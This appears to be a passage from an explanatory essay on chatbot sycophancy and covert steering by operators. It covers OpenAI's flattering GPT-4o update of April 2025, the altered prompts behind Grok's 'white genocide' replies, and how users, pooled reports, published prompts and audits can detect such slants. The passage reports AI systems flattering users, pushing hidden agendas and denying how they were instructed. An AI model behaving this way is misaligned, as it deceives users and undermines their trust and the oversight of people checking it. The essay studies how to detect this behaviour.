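The label has removed 12 of the 20 points of undeserved confidence. She could remove the rest only if she knew that this chatbot is sycophantic, and the label said only that it "may" agree with people when they are wrong. Real participants seem to have discounted much less than she did, so uncertainty about the chatbot can't be the whole explanation.

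### Interfaces with other metaphors

A banner has to compete with everything else on the screen. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) point out that people talk to chatbots in the same kind of window they use to text their friends, with pauses that look like thinking. In January 2026, they found that the notice on Claude's opening screen saying it is AI and can make mistakes was in the smallest type on the page. They propose building different metaphors into the interface.

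Some of their suggestions make the system seem less human. A chatbot could appear as a fire or a generator, with figures for the energy it uses, or as a data centre. The data centre idea draws on TalkTuner, an existing interface that shows users what the model has inferred about them. Other suggestions exaggerate the human likeness until it becomes uncomfortable. In one, the chatbot is a company employee who claps loudly after everything the user types. This is meant to show users that the praise is empty and that a company is watching.

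So and colleagues present these as provocations and have not tested them on users. They would probably affect the mirror belief in different ways. The generator shows people what it takes to produce an answer, but not whose interests the answer serves. TalkTuner could help a user see that a chatbot is tailoring its replies to her, though a screen full of facts about herself might also look like a mirror. So and colleagues also mention an existing device, a mechanical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder and shows that a model's words are imitation without intention. This may be a good reason not to mistake a chatbot for a friend, but someone who pictures a chatbot as a parrot is unlikely to wonder who sponsors it or who wrote its instructions.

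The metaphor of the clapping employee is more promising because an employee works for somebody. But the videos changed people's beliefs without detectably changing their overall reliance, which is a reason for caution. A metaphor that stays on screen might work better than a video seen once, or users might stop noticing it after a week.

### The California and New York bills

Ibrahim and colleagues connect their results to two pieces of legislation. One is California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025 and covers companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must clearly tell users that it is AI. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind her that it isn't human and that she should take a break, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Some of the law's other requirements, including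 a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, don't depend on what users believe.

The basic banner in the experiment resembles the first of these notices, and it had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. That is a good reason not to expect such a notice to protect people from flattery. But the experiment was a poor test of the notice's actual purpose, which is to stop people from thinking they are talking to a human, because participants probably already knew they were talking to a chatbot. They were also mostly aged 25 to 44 and had one short conversation about a conflict, so the results are weak evidence about a teenager who has talked to the same companion every night for months.

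Judging by its official title, New York's S9051B takes a different approach, banning AI companions that use features considered unsafe for minors. Research on labels is only indirectly relevant to a ban. There would be less need to restrict sycophancy if warnings protected people from it, but so far the evidence that they do is poor. Whether a ban would work better depends on whether it covers excessive agreement and whether regulators can recognise it. Orchinik and Rand's results make a better case for disclosure, though not the kind in the California law. They warned people that a chatbot can have motives, whereas someone told that a chatbot isn't human could still believe it is a mirror.

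## What users can check themselves and what needs outside checks

Even a user who takes a warning about hidden motives seriously can rarely tell from one conversation whether a particular chatbot is steering her, because she never sees the answer it would have given without the steering. In the phone example, the operator's line raises brand A's share of recommendations from 50% to 80%, but she sees only a recommendation for a phone that suits her request.

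### How many recommendations it takes

Each recommendation is weak evidence for or against favouritism. A recommendation for brand A is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely with favouritism as without it, and one for brand B is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. The user multiplies her odds of favouritism by these ratios, following Bayes' rule. If she starts at even odds and gets A, A and B, her odds become 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 ≈ 1.02, which is almost where she began.

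It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. The natural logarithm of 1.6 is about 0.470, and that of 0.4 is about −0.916. If the operator really is favouring brand A, the average recommendation adds

0.8 × 0.470 + 0.2 × (−0.916) ≈ 0.193

To go from even odds to 20 to 1 (about 95% sure), she needs a total of ln 20 ≈ 2.996. Dividing this by 0.193 gives 15.5, so she needs about 16 recommendations on average. The exact average is nearer 17, because the last recommendation usually takes her a little past the target. Seven in a row for brand A would be enough, but she would start with such a run only about one time in five. If she initially put the chance of favouritism at 10%, she would need about 27.

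A weaker slant, or a brand that was already popular, makes the task much harder:

| Brand A's share without favouritism | Brand A's share with favouritism | Recommendations needed on average, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 16 |
| 70% | 80% | 116 |
| 50% | 55% | about 600 |

These figures depend on her knowing what share brand A would get without favouritism, and normally she doesn't. If 13 of her 16 recommendations are for brand A, the operator may be favouring it, or brand A may make better phones at that price. If brand A would have got 80% anyway, every ratio is 1, and even a million recommendations would leave her at even odds. She could ask a different chatbot for comparison, but it was trained differently and may have its own sponsor.

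The recommendations also have to be independent. She would need to start a new conversation each time, with memory switched off, because a chatbot that can read its earlier recommendation may repeat it. Few people would do all this to buy one phone.

### Why sycophancy is easier to test

A user can test for sycophancy more easily because her own message triggers it, so she can create the missing comparison herself. She could say in one conversation that her tenancy agreement allows cats and in another that it forbids them, without knowing which is true. The adviser in the earlier example, who agrees with 80% of correct claims and 30% of incorrect ones, would agree with both statements 24% of the time. The chatbot that agrees with 95% of claims would do so about 90% of the time. Each pair of yeses multiplies the odds that she is talking to the agreeable chatbot by about 3.8, so three pairs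 on unrelated questions would raise even odds to about 53 to 1.

Some users have worked out similar tests. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examines 3,600 posts, with about 140,000 comments, from July to December 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that OpenAI doesn't run. Some posters tested ChatGPT on things they already knew. One, who relied on it for a startup, proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Others reworded their questions or pretended to be somebody else. Some gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticised work that ChatGPT had praised.

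A flawed business plan is a good test because the user knows what an honest answer would be. Another poster got contradictory answers about subjects such as medicine and cars and concluded that ChatGPT was built to agree with people, but chance could explain some of the contradictions. Comparing versions from memory is also risky. One poster remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed later versions for the flattery, but OpenAI withdrew the April update for being sycophantic.

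Most of these posters had already noticed sycophancy. The researchers found them by searching for 73 terms, including "flattery" and "praise", so the study can't show how many other users missed it.

### Theories that lead to complaints

The posters explained the sycophancy in different ways, and each explanation suggests a different person to fix it:

| Cause, according to posters | Typical reasoning | Who could fix it | What a user has reason to do |
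|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human raters reward answers that agree with them | The developer | Complain, unless she thinks nothing can be done |
| A business decision | Flattered people keep using the product | The developer or a regulator | Complain or leave |
| The user's own doing | The chatbot mirrors her tone and her muddled thinking | The user | Write a new prompt |

The last column is an inference, because the researchers list posters' theories and responses separately and don't say which went together. Posters wrote custom instructions, skipped over the compliments, switched to other chatbots or stopped using AI for personal matters. The researchers list no complaints to the developer. By their rough word count, about 8% of the discussion was about custom prompts.

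A user who blames the company may still change her prompt first, because that can help immediately, but she also has a reason to complain. A user who blames herself has no such reason, and if the new prompt works, it will seem to confirm that she was at fault.

One version of the self-blaming theory is partly right. A poster thought that each user's conversations shape how ChatGPT treats others, so people who enjoy praise cause it to praise everyone else. Something like this contributed to the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering.

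### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI, the update did well in automated tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the trial users were also more likely to come back daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the update's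 over-the-top validation.

The wider public noticed within days, and people shared examples on social media. Axios' *AI sycophancy* describes Reddit users comparing replies that praised people for stopping their medication. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Goldman writes that she enjoyed ChatGPT's praise for an article outline until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate.

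The trial measured whether users liked the answers, so it could not show whether any of them had noticed the flattery. The release also made the change unusually easy for the public to notice, because people who used ChatGPT every day could ask the same sorts of questions on Wednesday and Saturday and get very different replies. If the same change had taken a year, far fewer people would probably have noticed it.

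Users could not have found the cause by themselves. The leaked system prompts probably misled them, and they couldn't see the changes in training, such as the new reward based on users' ratings, that had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which users could not have learned from talking to the chatbot.

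Users also couldn't easily judge the version they got back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a model from late March, which was also sycophantic, because the company didn't want to lose that model's improvements in maths, science and coding. Public complaints had led OpenAI to withdraw the version that people found ridiculous, but a less obviously sycophantic one became the default again. OpenAI did not release its less validating GPT-5 until August.

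An earlier sign that something was wrong came in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The senders weren't complaining, and many had probably noticed nothing wrong. But someone who read many of the emails together could see a pattern that the senders couldn't.

### Grok's altered instructions in May 2025

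On 14 May 2025, Grok began to answer unrelated questions on X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users who had asked about subjects such as baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service noticed almost immediately, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025). The computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?", and she got an answer about attacks on white farmers, according to Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with ‘white genocide'?* (2025). She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear too often.

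In this case, one answer was strong evidence. Suppose an unaltered Grok would bring up South African farmers in one of every 10,000 replies to a photo of a dog, and an altered one in half of them. A single such reply would then multiply the odds of tampering by 5,000, compared with 1.6 for a recommendation of brand A. The reply was also hard to explain as a reflection of the user, since neither the photo nor the question involved South Africa.

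Grok also answers in public, so people could see whether others were getting the same replies. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* journalist, wrote that he couldn't stop reading the replies, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Conversations with most chatbots are private. If the instruction had affected only private questions about South Africa, each user would have seen a slanted answer on the subject she raised, and the change might have lasted much longer.

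Users still couldn't tell who had changed Grok or how. Some asked Grok itself, which was a poor way to find out. NBC DFW reports that on Thursday morning the chatbot denied having been programmed to give answers promoting such ideas. That evening, xAI said someone had bypassed its usual review and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company named nobody and, as VentureBeat notes, didn't say exactly what had changed. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

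### Pooled user reports

Pooling reports makes it much easier to get enough evidence, because 16 people who each ask about phones once provide as much evidence as one person who asks 16 times. But the pool has to include ordinary answers as well as suspicious ones. If reports come only from people who got brand A and felt uneasy, every report will name brand A whether or not the operator is favouring it.

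Collecting whole conversations from volunteers, as MonitrLLM does, can also include people who never complain because they blame their own wording. Someone else can then look for patterns that the volunteers missed. But the volunteers have to give up some privacy, and they may not be typical users.

A pool that started before the operator added its line would also provide the missing baseline. Researchers would see brand A's share jump from about 50% to about 80%. If the line had been there from the start, they would see no jump and again would not know whether brand A makes better phones.

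Pooled ratings can even make things worse if they record only what people like, as OpenAI's probably did.

Companies hold the most complete records of conversations and complaints, so outsiders depend on what they release. On 9 December 2025, a group of US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, asking them to publish summary statistics on complaints about sycophancy, keep a public log of incidents, and notify users directly after exposing them to potentially harmful answers. They asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. The letter covered sycophantic and delusional answers but not paid recommendations.

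### Published system prompts

Publishing a system prompt can protect people who never read it, because one reader who spots a problem can alert the others. In February 2025, several X users found a line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore sources saying Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI removed the line after people pointed it out. The company said an employee had added it without asking anyone. Grok's answers alone would have been weaker evidence, because a user can't see which sources a chatbot has ignored.

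Of the eight large developers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts in late 2025. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own website and apps but not its API, the service that other companies use to build products on Claude. A phone shop that built an assistant this way would write its own instructions, and customers would have to rely on the shop to publish them. The European Union's AI Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but users may not see it.

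Even published prompts may be incomplete or out of date. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI's published prompt history was missing one of the lines the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. The line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison recommended that xAI publish new prompts automatically instead of by hand.

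Publishing a chatbot's instructions doesn't prevent harm either. Just before those posts, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Anyone could have read the new line, but to prevent the harm, readers would have had to predict its effects within days.

CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* reports that Musk first explained Grok's antisemitic posts by saying it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Like the mirror belief, this explanation places the cause in the user's message. Within days, xAI was blaming an update to its own code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The two explanations are compatible, because one of the lines xAI blamed told Grok to reflect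 the post it was answering. But someone who heard only the first explanation would have thought users were the problem.

Some slants don't come from the prompt. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of why Grok 4, when people asked for its opinion, searched for what Musk or the company had said. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company. A reader who checked the prompt for an instruction to consult Musk might not have found one. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that xAI also revealed little about Grok's training data or how it shaped the model's behaviour.

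### Disclosure of paid placement

If a chatbot has to label paid recommendations, a customer can learn from one answer that a recommendation is paid, instead of having to infer it from many answers. However, most people who saw labels in the bookshop experiment still reported no bias.

Payment disclosures don't cover other reasons a chatbot might favor a product. A company that tells its chatbot to recommend its own phones has no sponsor to declare, and a model may favor one brand because of its training text.

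A customer can't tell an honest company with no sponsors from a dishonest one that leaves off the labels, so someone has to enforce the labeling rule. A regulator with access to a company's contracts and invoices could search them for undisclosed deals, then check whether the chatbot's recommendations match those deals.

### Independent audits

An auditor who can edit the system prompt can produce the comparison that users never see. In the phone example, she would send the same question many times with the operator's line and many times without it. About 40 answers from each version would give her an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 80%. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% would take about 1,600 answers from each, which a computer program could collect much more easily than a shopper could. The answers without the operator's line also give her a baseline,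 so she doesn't have to guess how good brand A's phones are.

This works less well for slants that come from training. An auditor can't delete a preference from the weights and see what remains, as she can with a line in a prompt. She could compare the model with an older version, but she couldn't tell from a difference alone which was slanted. Training records might be more useful. In OpenAI's case, they would have shown the new reward based on users' ratings.

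An audit's result also applies only to the version the auditor tested. Somebody altered Grok's prompt one night, and the strange replies had largely stopped by the next day, so an annual audit would almost certainly have missed the change. To catch such changes, auditors would need a reliable record of every change to the prompt, or continuous access to the live service.

Auditors may also depend on the company for access or payment. The attorneys general asked for audits that regulators could review. They also asked companies to let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish the findings without company approval. Without such conditions, a company could choose a friendly auditor or withhold an embarrassing result.

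Finally, auditors have to know what to test. OpenAI's formal tests missed the flattery because none of them measured it. Users' reports can suggest tests that specialists haven't thought of. For example, few auditors would have started looking for political bias with a photo from a dog show.
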